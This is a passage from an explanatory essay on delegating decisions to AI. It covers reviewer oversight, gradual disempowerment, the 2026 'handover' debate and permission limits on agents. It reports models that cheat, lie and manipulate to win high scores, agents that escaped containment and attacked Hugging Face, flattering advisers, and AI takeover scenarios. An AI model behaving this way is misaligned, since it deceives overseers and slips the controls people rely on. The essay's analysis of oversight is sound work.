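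Explanations from the system are a weaker substitute, because the same system produces them. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, although this doesn't establish that the explanations caused the improvement. Park mentions another possibility from economics, having competing advocates expose each other's omissions. A company could ask a second system, ideally from a different vendor, to make the best case for applicants the first one rejected.

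With the bird photographs, people improved on the AI's answers when they were better at the task than it was, which shows the value of *competence*. Reviewers have to keep practising to preserve that skill. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time, and a recruiter could fill one vacancy in ten without the system. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in a system's output to see whether the reviewer notices them. This would reveal fading attention before a real mistake got through, but they acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results to judge staff.

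The reviewer also needs real power to refuse. If the recruiter rejects all ten names, someone has to give her more names and more time. Otherwise the job stays empty and she has to explain why to her manager. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval. A small firm may have no such reviewer, because the person who knows enough to review the shortlist is often the one who needs the post filled.

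Researchers have tested few of these measures on people who supervise AI agents at work, and all of them use up some of the time that delegation saves. The recruiter's sample and shortlist take her three hours, compared with the 40 she would need to read everything, and many employers would accept that. There is no comparable option for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that effective oversight may be impractical at such speeds and, where it is possible, can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work alone.

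People can also contribute before the final approval. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though few of the earlier experiments had tried this and the newer ones don't prove that the division was the cause. The recruiter could write the selection criteria and conduct the interviews while the system checks qualifications and work permits. She would then decide what the company was looking for, even though she would approve fewer individual outputs than before.

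## Can many sensible delegations add up to a loss of control that nobody chose?

The recruiter's employer can still switch the software off and have people read every application. That would be much harder if its experienced recruiters had left, its competitors were filling posts within a day, and applicants' own AI tools had raised the number of applications for each job from 400 to 4,000. The software would then have become indispensable without anyone deciding that it should.

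*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that this loss could become permanent even if each system did what its user asked.

### Why institutions serve people

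Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people's work and cooperation.
3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these institutions already reward things that harm people, AI systems may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
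5. Losses in one institution cause losses in the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. For over a century, about 60 per cent of national income in the United States has gone to pay for work, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people have money because firms need their work, and firms produce what people want because people can pay for it. If firms stopped needing that work, people would lose their pay and much of their influence over what firms produce.

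Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising the population his soldiers come from. Kulveit and colleagues think this need, more than elections, has kept governments responsive and pushed many of them to provide schools and extend political rights.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can also produce ideas and pass them on, so such an ideology could now outlast its followers. A small example is Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models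 from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

These institutions may fail to correct each other. A government could tax AI companies and support people who lose their jobs, but the companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Support payments also make citizens depend on the government, where previously the government depended on the taxes they paid from their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost their economic influence must then rely entirely on their political influence.

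### Two earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar decline in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning is better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals people care about, such as fewer crimes. A police force that relied on such a system might lower its reported crime by discouraging complaints. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to do this too, and that AI would also be pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Christiano expected informed people to disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, because most of them would be getting richer.

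Andrew Critch's "production web" puts more emphasis on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he imagines companies that automate their management and then trade mostly with one another, because human-run firms are too slow. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from these companies. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to carry it out.

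Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others carry on and he catches up. In the same way, if one company held back from automating, others would take its place, as in the game between two firms that can each replace their staff. He therefore proposes reducing the competitive pressure as well as making each company's AI safer. Both accounts are stories that show how such an outcome could happen, but they don't show that it is likely.

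### An illustration: a state that stops living on wages

In an invented example, a country produces $1,000 billion a year, of which $600 billion goes to wages and $400 billion to profits, and the government taxes both at 30 per cent. Some years later, AI-run firms have doubled output to $2,000 billion, but wages have fallen to $100 billion. The government compares two programmes that each cost $8 billion a year. Better schools would raise wages by 5 per cent, and a better power supply for data centres would raise profits by 5 per cent.

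| In billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 100 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,900 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 600 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Net effect of better schools on the budget | +1 | −6.5 |
| Net effect of a better power supply on the budget | −2 | +20.5 |
| Wage tax lost if a tenth of workers stop working | 18 (6% of revenue) | 3 (0.5% of revenue) |

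Before the change, the schools paid for themselves and the power supply didn't. Now the power supply pays for itself and the schools don't. The government has twice as much money and could afford the schools more easily, but it no longer has a financial reason to build them. Workers have also lost leverage, because a strike that once cost the treasury 6 per cent of its revenue now costs it 0.5 per cent.

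The table leaves out votes. Parents can still remove a government that neglects schools, and a finance minister may care about children as well as revenue. The illustration shows only that one of several reasons to serve people has gone. The closest evidence on how much that matters comes from *rentier states*, whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can be more independent of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

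The comparison with rentier states is easy to overstate. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use by the token, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens but allow them little say in government. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. These cases suggest that people are more likely to lose political influence than income, and that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives.

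### Can people take back what they have delegated?

The retailer has the legal right to stop its model from paying refunds, and an engineer can disconnect the payment tool in a few minutes. But withdrawing can become more expensive over the years, even if the right to do it stays the same, and the retailer may be unable to afford it. If it dismissed its clerks two years ago, it would have to recruit and train new ones while customers who were used to instant refunds went elsewhere.

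The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that an institution can have the right to remove an AI system without having the means to do it quickly. Hegseth could order Claude's removal in a day, but his department expected to need months to carry out the order. The department was also giving up only one company's model, which is much easier than giving up AI altogether.

Tesla cut back its automation in 2018, and it was expensive. Elon Musk had promised to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, using robots for much of the work that other carmakers left to people. The robots couldn't keep up. Musk told CBS in April 2018 that Tesla had torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts. The company also added an assembly line in a tent that relied far more on people. It reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, six months late. Tesla lost more than $1.4 billion in the first half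 of 2018, partly because of the problems with the robots.

Tesla could recover because it could still hire assembly workers and its rivals relied on them too. Kulveit and colleagues expect these conditions to disappear. They describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for a job, and firms stop training them, because they expect AI to take it over. Skills could therefore become scarce before AI is good enough to replace them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this to government. If officials come to see public deliberation as slow and delegate more, people get less practice at it and become less able to challenge the systems' decisions. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as an argument, not a finding.

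In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said they eventually couldn't reverse this, both because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them. The first reason would apply even if every AI system were perfectly obedient.

However, people can depend on a system without being disempowered by it. A city can't do without its waterworks, but its residents can still replace the people who run them. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. When an AI system is hard to withdraw, people are less likely to be able to restore lost influence, but the difficulty doesn't show that they have lost it.

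### Would owners, voters and loyal advisers keep control?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, made the most detailed case against the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), which he called very rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that someone still owns the AI-run firms, and by default those owners are human. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the human owners. If they do, their wages may fall to the cost of running them, because anyone can make more copies.

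Human owners also would not fall far behind if they spent some of their income on themselves. Suppose an AI-run fund reinvests 99 per cent of its returns, a human family reinvests 95 per cent, and both earn the same rate of return. By the time the fund has grown 10,000-fold, the family's wealth has grown almost 6,900-fold, which leaves the family poorer relative to the fund but far from powerless.

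Most people own too little to live on, so they would depend on the law to redirect the gains. Davidson thinks governments could easily tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. In the illustration, raising the tax on profits from 30 to 50 per cent would bring in another $380 billion a year, more than the $350 billion in take-home pay that workers had lost. The tax could therefore cover the loss, provided the firms don't move abroad to avoid it. Keeping the payments going would be harder. A firm pays wages because it needs the work, but the recipients of a public payment have only their votes to protect it. Kulveit and colleagues regard taxes and restrictions mostly as stopgaps that need international agreement, because the more profit such a measure takes away, the more firms gain by getting round it.

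Ownership can also fail to preserve control. The English landed aristocracy held most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example Kulveit and colleagues take from Beren Millidge. Christiano expected investors to own ever more profitable companies while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving. These investors would have formal authority without real authority, like the shareholders Aghion and Tirole describe.

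Davidson replies that if developers learn to make AI systems reliably honest, a president or chief executive could ask whether current policy will make her lose control, and get a correct answer. She would then have every reason to act on it. Only a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson finds it hard to see how these people could lose power unless their AI systems were working against them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite honest, well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In 2024, Critch put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that ends in extinction at 50 per cent. Both estimates are personal guesses, and the gap between them shows how little evidence there is to constrain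 them.

Honest advisers would help a great deal, but only if people want them. Davidson himself sketches a world with about 20 frontier developers in which most customers prefer AI systems that play down the risks, and dismiss warnings from the minority who choose more truthful systems. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval than usual to conversations that could have distorted their judgement, which lends this scenario some support.

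Even good advice can leave someone dependent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI adviser over time and measures her loss of control as

*disempowerment = what she could have achieved alone at the start − what she can now expect to achieve*

Both amounts are measured against her original goals, so a change of mind doesn't count as a gain. A benevolent adviser reduces the loss and may leave her better off overall. But under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, she could achieve less by ignoring it, even though her goals haven't changed. This matters little while the adviser remains loyal, but a good deal if the developer replaces it with a worse version.

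Davidson also doubts that moderately flawed AI would last long enough to disempower everyone slowly. He argues that developers would set millions of AI systems to work on the flaws. These systems would either fix them or be bad enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be a seizure of power. He admits there could be a middle case, in which developers know how to make AI truthful but choose not to because customers don't ask for it.

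Davidson's objections are strongest as reasons to think that the people at the top would keep control. That is little comfort to someone who lives on wages, and Davidson agrees that markets and politics could concentrate power in a few dozen people without anybody planning it. For most people, then, the dispute is more about who would end up with influence than about whether they could lose their own.

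### Would people notice in time?

Gradual change gives people time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also organise, strike, regulate and refuse, and he expects major conflict over AI that could divert or reverse the trend. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* records the simpler objection that people already use software far better than they are at many tasks, and this hasn't generally disempowered them.

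That record is reassuring about tools such as calculators, which leave people to decide what to calculate and why, but it is weaker evidence about systems that take over those decisions too. Jedlička is right that people won't simply watch, but in the illustration, a strike's effect depends on its timing. Workers who strike while wages provide 60 per cent of the government's revenue can force it to negotiate. If they wait until the share is 5 per cent, they will need allies whom the government still depends on.

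The usual economic statistics may not reveal a loss of control. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. Output and pay could therefore grow for years even if their argument is right. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount those systems spend without supervision.

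Those figures would measure how much people had delegated, but Davidson also expects extensive delegation and thinks it could go well. Evidence about how conflicts of interest are resolved would distinguish the two views. Suppose wage taxes shrink in several democracies, and voters then demand a costly limit on AI firms. If the governments pass and enforce it, ownership and law are working as Davidson expects. If they repeatedly give way to firms or foreign competition even though polls show no change in public opinion, Kulveit and colleagues have the better explanation.

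Organisations could test more directly whether they can reverse a delegation. A hospital or tax office could run one department without its AI systems for a week each year and record the delays, the errors and the extra staff it needed. Stable results would suggest that people could still take the work back. If the delays, errors or staffing needs rose every year, managers would have a reason to keep more staff in practice while there were still experienced people to train them.

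## Should people ever hand major decisions to AI, and who could consent to it?

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose control of their institutions without choosing to. By the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing over whether to give up some of that control on purpose. They use *handover* to mean transferring society's major decisions, such as those of government, to AI. They disagree about how well AI systems would govern and whether anyone has the right to put them in charge.

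### The dispute of autumn 2026

In a Harvard lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described and rejected what he calls "the silent consensus." He published the lecture in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, as his own view and not OpenAI's. He thinks many people who work on AI expect humans to lose their place as the main force in world affairs but rarely say so, though he doesn't accuse them of a secret plan. Some welcome the prospect, while others dislike it but can't picture a lasting alternative once machines are far more intelligent than people.

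The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of the idea in the Astral Codex Ten post *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes handover from "successionism", which he considers very bad and describes as the belief that AI should replace people even if it has to kill them or override their interests. A supporter of handover puts human interests first, but thinks AI systems with the right aims might serve those interests better if given control.

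In November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" for AI if people had to give up all control over the future in return. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. The Straits Times reported both remarks in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

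Three days later, Axios reported that support for handing over some decisions was common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, some employees associated with Dario Amodei believe that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios didn't name its sources, so outsiders can't tell how many employees think this or how much authority they have in mind.

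Axios also cited an old Anthropic slide. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up story, says the slide described the future the company wanted as "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and quotes more of it, with the phrase in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years. Kaplan may have meant it as a hope, a joke or a topic for discussion, so the slide is weak evidence of company policy.

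Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he thinks the same applies to government by AI. He treats automating particular tasks as a separate question, on which his view is "mixed".

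The Straits Times reports this denial alongside two earlier remarks that the post did not address. In February he told The New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That is consistent with his post if he meant jobs such as driving a car, which he now gives as an example of a task. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would give orders to humans. He was not recommending this, but a system that gives people orders is doing more than a task. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter TheZvi, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but wonders what the "democratic control" Amodei asks for would mean in practice.

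The companies' positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also disavows the silent consensus. Amodei accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate the same work as his company's. He has a point, since OpenAI has also delegated much of its research to agents. According to Yeni Şafak, the rivals privately worry that talk of ceding control will provoke a political backlash, which also gives them a commercial reason to speak up.

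### What could justify a handover?

Alexander compares the state to a company that provides services such as public order and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, cities would use them, and he sees no reason in principle to treat legislators differently. In one of his five scenarios, the United States amends its constitution and a future version of Claude runs for president against four human politicians. It cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with the reader on policy more than the other candidates do. Alexander asks whether the reader would vote against it because it runs in a data centre. He thinks bad politicians have already caused many deaths, so refusing a better candidate also does harm.

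Alexander also offers handover as a defence against the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, in which AI means a leader no longer needs other people's cooperation. Requiring several officials to approve each military order wouldn't be enough, because they could conspire. He therefore suggests AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself and would refuse to join a coup. He accepts that this is already a kind of handover, because the government would ultimately depend on its machines' values.

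He calls the idea "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish army's role as guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. The comparison also suggests a danger, because the Turkish army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, claiming each time to protect the state. If a president and a court disagreed about who had won an election, an AI army would have to decide which of them to obey in order to uphold democracy, and nobody would be strong enough to overrule it.

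Other people think handover is the likely result of building AI far more capable than humans, whether or not it is desirable. Ball argues that competition gives managers a strong incentive to step aside when they only slow their company's AI systems down. Mowshowitz says every plan he knows for avoiding handover would collapse or lead to something worse, except not building superintelligent AI. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for keeping such systems under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

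Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, thinks people should keep control. According to Mowshowitz, Barak proposes that people use AI to monitor AI, and keep well-aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones could never endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

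Another alternative is Plan A, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that runs to 2040. Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly, so that neither has to race the other. He calls it a wish list, and it assumes that America makes only good choices. But even if all such plans fail, that wouldn't show that handover would go well. It would be at least as good a reason not to build the systems that would make handover hard to avoid.

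### Why it could be a mistake

Alexander stipulates that his AI presidential candidate has good aims, but real voters would have to find out whether theirs did. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly, and no known remedy is reliable. Voters might therefore be unable to tell an honest candidate from one that had learned what voters and testers reward.

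Voters can't be sure of human politicians' aims either, but they can remove those who turn out badly. They might be able to do the same with an AI president elected for four years, as long as it couldn't use its abilities to stay in office. Uncertainty about a system's aims is much more dangerous when the decision to give it power is permanent.

An invented example shows how much this matters even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose an AI government would save 10,000 lives a year if its aims were sound but cause 50,000 deaths a year if they were flawed, and nobody could remove it once it took over. The table shows the average number of lives saved over 50 years if people hand over power now, or if they first spend five years on tests that would reveal any flaw.

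| Chance that its aims are flawed | Hand over now | Test for five years first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 470,000 | 445,500 |
| 10% | 200,000 | 405,000 |
| 50% | −1,000,000 | 225,000 |

At a 10 per cent risk, handing over now is better than never doing so, but testing first saves twice as many lives. Testing would still be worthwhile if it took 27 years. At a 1 per cent risk, the delay does more harm than the tests do good. A supporter of immediate, permanent handover therefore needs to show that the risk is already very small or that further testing would teach people nothing. If testing would teach them nothing, a high risk is a reason never to hand over. Christiano estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance of an AI takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

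These numbers don't include any value that people place on governing themselves. Ball argues that having a neighbour with better judgement doesn't take away his standing as a citizen, and that a more intelligent machine shouldn't either. The philosopher David Estlund makes a related point in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better is therefore entitled to give orders. A doctor may be right about your diet without having the right to control what you eat. Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection doesn't address this difference between knowledge and authority, because a rubbish collector can't tax people or put them in prison.

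Alexander could find more support in Joseph Raz, who argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by relying on their own judgement. An excellent AI legislator might pass that test. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Most people would include the choice of a spouse. Amodei would also include government, whereas Alexander sees government mainly as a way to let people pursue their own goals.

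### Is there a line between a task and government?

Amodei's examples of tasks are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing a whole piece of software. Few people would call any of these governing. In two harder cases, a single job contains both a task and a decision about how to treat people.

The first is *medical triage*, in which staff decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it. An AI system estimates that a 70-year-old man has an 80 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator and would then live another 10 years, while a 30-year-old woman has a 50 per cent chance and would live another 50. The hospital should choose the man if it wants to save as many patients as possible, but the woman if it wants to save as many years of life as possible, because her expected gain is 25 years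 and his is 8.

The hospital has good reason to give the task of estimating those chances to whoever does it best. Choosing between the two rules is closer to governing, because it settles how much each person's life counts when people disagree about that. A hospital that told the system to "do the most good" would be delegating that choice as well, perhaps without noticing. Triage is life-critical, so Amodei's February remark doesn't show which part of it he would hand over to AI.

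*Interest rates* raise the same difficulty for a whole country. Economists often compare a central bank's decisions with a rule that John Taylor published in 1993:

*interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap*

All the quantities are percentages. The output gap is how far the economy is producing above or below the level it can sustain. If inflation is 4 per cent and output is 2 per cent too low, the rule gives an interest rate of 6 per cent. Someone who cares more about unemployment might raise the last weight from 0.5 to 1, which lowers the rate to 5 per cent. The lower rate helps people looking for work or paying off a mortgage, while the higher one protects people whose savings are losing value. An AI system might forecast inflation better than any economist, but a better forecast doesn't determine how much unemployment a country should accept to reduce inflation.

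Many democracies already leave much of this judgement to unelected officials. The legislature sets the central bank's goals, the officials serve fixed terms and answer questions in public, and a later legislature can change the law. If that arrangement is legitimate, it is hard to see why using an AI system under the same conditions would necessarily amount to the rule by AI that Amodei rejects. It would if the system could choose its own goals or nobody could replace it.

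Amodei's line therefore can't be a list of permitted subjects. It matters more who sets the aims, who settles the cases those aims don't cover, and whether people can change their minds. An ordinary task can have consequences as large as those of government. Writing software, for example, includes writing the next version of Claude, and Amodei accepts that AI systems could improve faster than people can control if they do this too autonomously. He doesn't want a single decision-maker for such questions, and expects society, governments, companies and consumers each to settle some of them. In practice, a company that releases a product often decides first.

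### Who could give consent?

John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free, and that only their own consent can place them under political power. On this view, a company can consent on its own behalf but not on the public's. Anthropic may let Claude change Anthropic's code because Anthropic owns it. But Anthropic has no right to govern the public, so it can't give Claude that right. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar defect, since ministers let software claim debts they had no power to claim themselves.

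The newsletter Obsolete makes this objection to Amodei, arguing that there is "a world of difference" between individuals who hand over particular decisions and a few technologists who make that choice for everyone, permanently. It accepts that if robots became much better surgeons than people, letting humans operate could be wrong. But it argues that a democratic process would first ask whether to build AI that replaces human labour, whereas companies ask only how people would like to adjust it. When Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it trains Claude on, the company kept the right to decide what to do with their answers.

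In 2025 Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people, himself included, were making decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. When CBS asked him in September 2026 whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he preferred oversight by several democracies together, because a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could. He expects that to take years, although he has written that the kind of AI that worries him could arrive as soon as 2027. The investor Bill Gurley wants founders and regulators to disclose in the meantime where they stand on handing control to AI, as Parekh reports. The public would then know what it was being asked to accept, but disclosure wouldn't give anyone permission to go ahead.

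People do not consent to rule by AI just by using AI products. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume compared subjects who can't afford to leave their country to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave. Staying aboard hardly shows that he accepts the captain's authority. Someone whose employer, bank and tax office all rely on AI is in much the same position.

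Hume's argument is awkward for critics of handover too, because hardly anyone has consented to their present government. If legitimacy required everyone's consent, no state would be legitimate. Many political philosophers instead look for a fair procedure, in which everybody has an equal say and the losers can try again. This is why a majority can bind a minority on taxes but has a much weaker claim to bind it to a permanent handover, which would take away the losers' chance to win the next vote. Locke thought that even a legislature couldn't transfer its power to make laws, because the people had authorised it to make laws, not to make new legislators.

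The majority would also be a small share of the people affected. About 155 million Americans voted for president in 2024, so a bare majority of them would be less than 1 per cent of the world's population. An AI system that controlled the world's strongest army and economy would affect the other 99 per cent, as well as people not yet born.

The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a way to judge more limited grants of power. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he uses the title phrase for automated systems through which some people exercise power over others, for example by determining what they can see or which benefits they receive. He argues that such power needs a justification for what it does, how it does it and who exercises it. Good results justify only what it does. Electing Claude for a four-year term would partly justify who exercises the power, but the company that trained Claude would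 have shaped its values without standing for election.

Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who govern owe the public enough explanation for people to judge whether they are using their power properly. An AI president could produce a fluent explanation for every decision, and Alexander assumes it would be truthful. But citizens would still need a way to check that the reasons it gave had actually produced the decision.

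Alexander's "Parliament of Angels" comes closer to meeting these demands. Each citizen trains an AI representative on their own political views, and the representatives spend thousands of hours negotiating laws. A citizen can overrule her representative and vote directly. She can also give or withdraw her consent, and no company or majority can do either for her. Much would still depend on who built the representatives, since a slight bias in a model used by millions of people could decide a close vote. People who refused to have a representative would still have to obey the laws, but they could campaign to abolish the system at the next vote. They couldn't do that in Alexander's most extreme scenario, which Parekh describes as asking a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

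## Which technical and organisational limits keep a delegation narrow and revocable?

A citizen in Alexander's Parliament of Angels can overrule her AI representative or withdraw her consent at any time. Most organisations want the same control over much smaller grants of power, such as permission to order supplies or reset passwords. They can get much of it from computer security methods that long predate AI agents. These methods are harder to apply to agents because agents choose their own steps, so the person who grants a permission often doesn't know how the agent will use it.

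### Limits on a single agent

| Limit | What it restricts | Who operates it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access | The tools and data the agent can reach | Engineers who set up its account | Setup work, and tasks that fail for want of a permission |
| Caps on money and scope | The size, number and kind of actions | A budget holder sets them and a payment service enforces them | Good purchases that the agent has to refer or drop |
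| Expiry date | How long a permission lasts | The system that issues the credential | Regular renewals |
| Approval before irreversible acts | Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders | A reviewer with authority over the matter | Delay and the reviewer's attention |
| Signed authorisation | Whom the agent can act for, and in what | The user signs and the outside service checks | Many services have to adopt a common standard |
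| Activity log | Nothing directly, but it lets people trace a fault | Staff who keep it out of the agent's reach | Storage and reading time |
| Suspension and restoration | Further harm, and some of the harm already done | Employees with authority to stop the agent | Backups, and staff who can take over |

*Least privilege* means that an agent has only the access its task requires. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies to enforce such limits in the surrounding software instead of relying on the agent's instructions. The cap on the retailer's payment tool was a limit of this kind.

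Trimming an agent's permissions after it has chosen a plan can still leave it with too much access. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that has to prepare a report. It could process a set of approved records on the company's own machines, or fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The outside service may need every permission in the second plan, although the task itself doesn't. Zhou and Zhang therefore want an agent to look first for an adequate plan *π* whose required permissions *A(π)* fall within its existing grant *G*:

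*A(π) ⊆ G*

Only if it finds none should it ask for more access or propose a more modest result.

Caps and expiry dates limit the damage even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. An expiry date also removes access from agents that people have forgotten about. Shorter permissions mean more interruptions, so companies compromise. In Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval for a terminal command can be permanent within a project. The user has to approve again if a later command looks suspicious.

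Approval is the most demanding limit to operate because it takes up people's attention. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

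This arrangement saves the engineers' attention for cases where it can make a difference. But the case study gives no error rates, and actions described as "reversible" may not be fully reversible. If the agent gives a reset password to the wrong person, an engineer can reset it again, but can't undo what that person read in the meantime.

Most of the evidence for these limits comes from company case studies and technical papers that show a mechanism working under stated assumptions. Zhou and Zhang list the assumptions for each family of mechanisms they survey. Some mechanisms depend on an accurate description of what a tool does, which can go out of date when the maker changes the tool. Others depend on every action passing through the checkpoint. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had left the environment where OpenAI's limits applied, so permission design works best alongside strong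 containment and models that stay within their limits.

### Showing whom an agent acts for

A shop dealing with an AI agent can't see what the user told the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that would identify the AI agent and its user and list the agent's permissions, so the shop could verify whom the agent acts for and whether that person has permitted the action. The user would sign the credential cryptographically, which would let the shop detect a forged or altered copy. Much of the technology already exists, because the proposal extends OAuth 2.0, a standard that people use when they let a scheduling app read their calendar.

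Suppose a man wants an agent to buy him a flight for under $600. With a signed authorisation, the booking service could store his card and refuse any fare above $600, whatever the agent requested. The service would also know it was dealing with an agent. Amazon complained that it could not tell this when Comet visited its store.

The payment industry is building similar systems. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's payment protocol ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a transaction, OpenAI and Stripe have published a standard for agents at checkout, and Visa has a standard that lets merchants authenticate agents.

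IMDA describes a strictly limited delegation at Terminal 3, a data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a new authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against this authorisation. The hardware also holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent never receives them and can't leak them.

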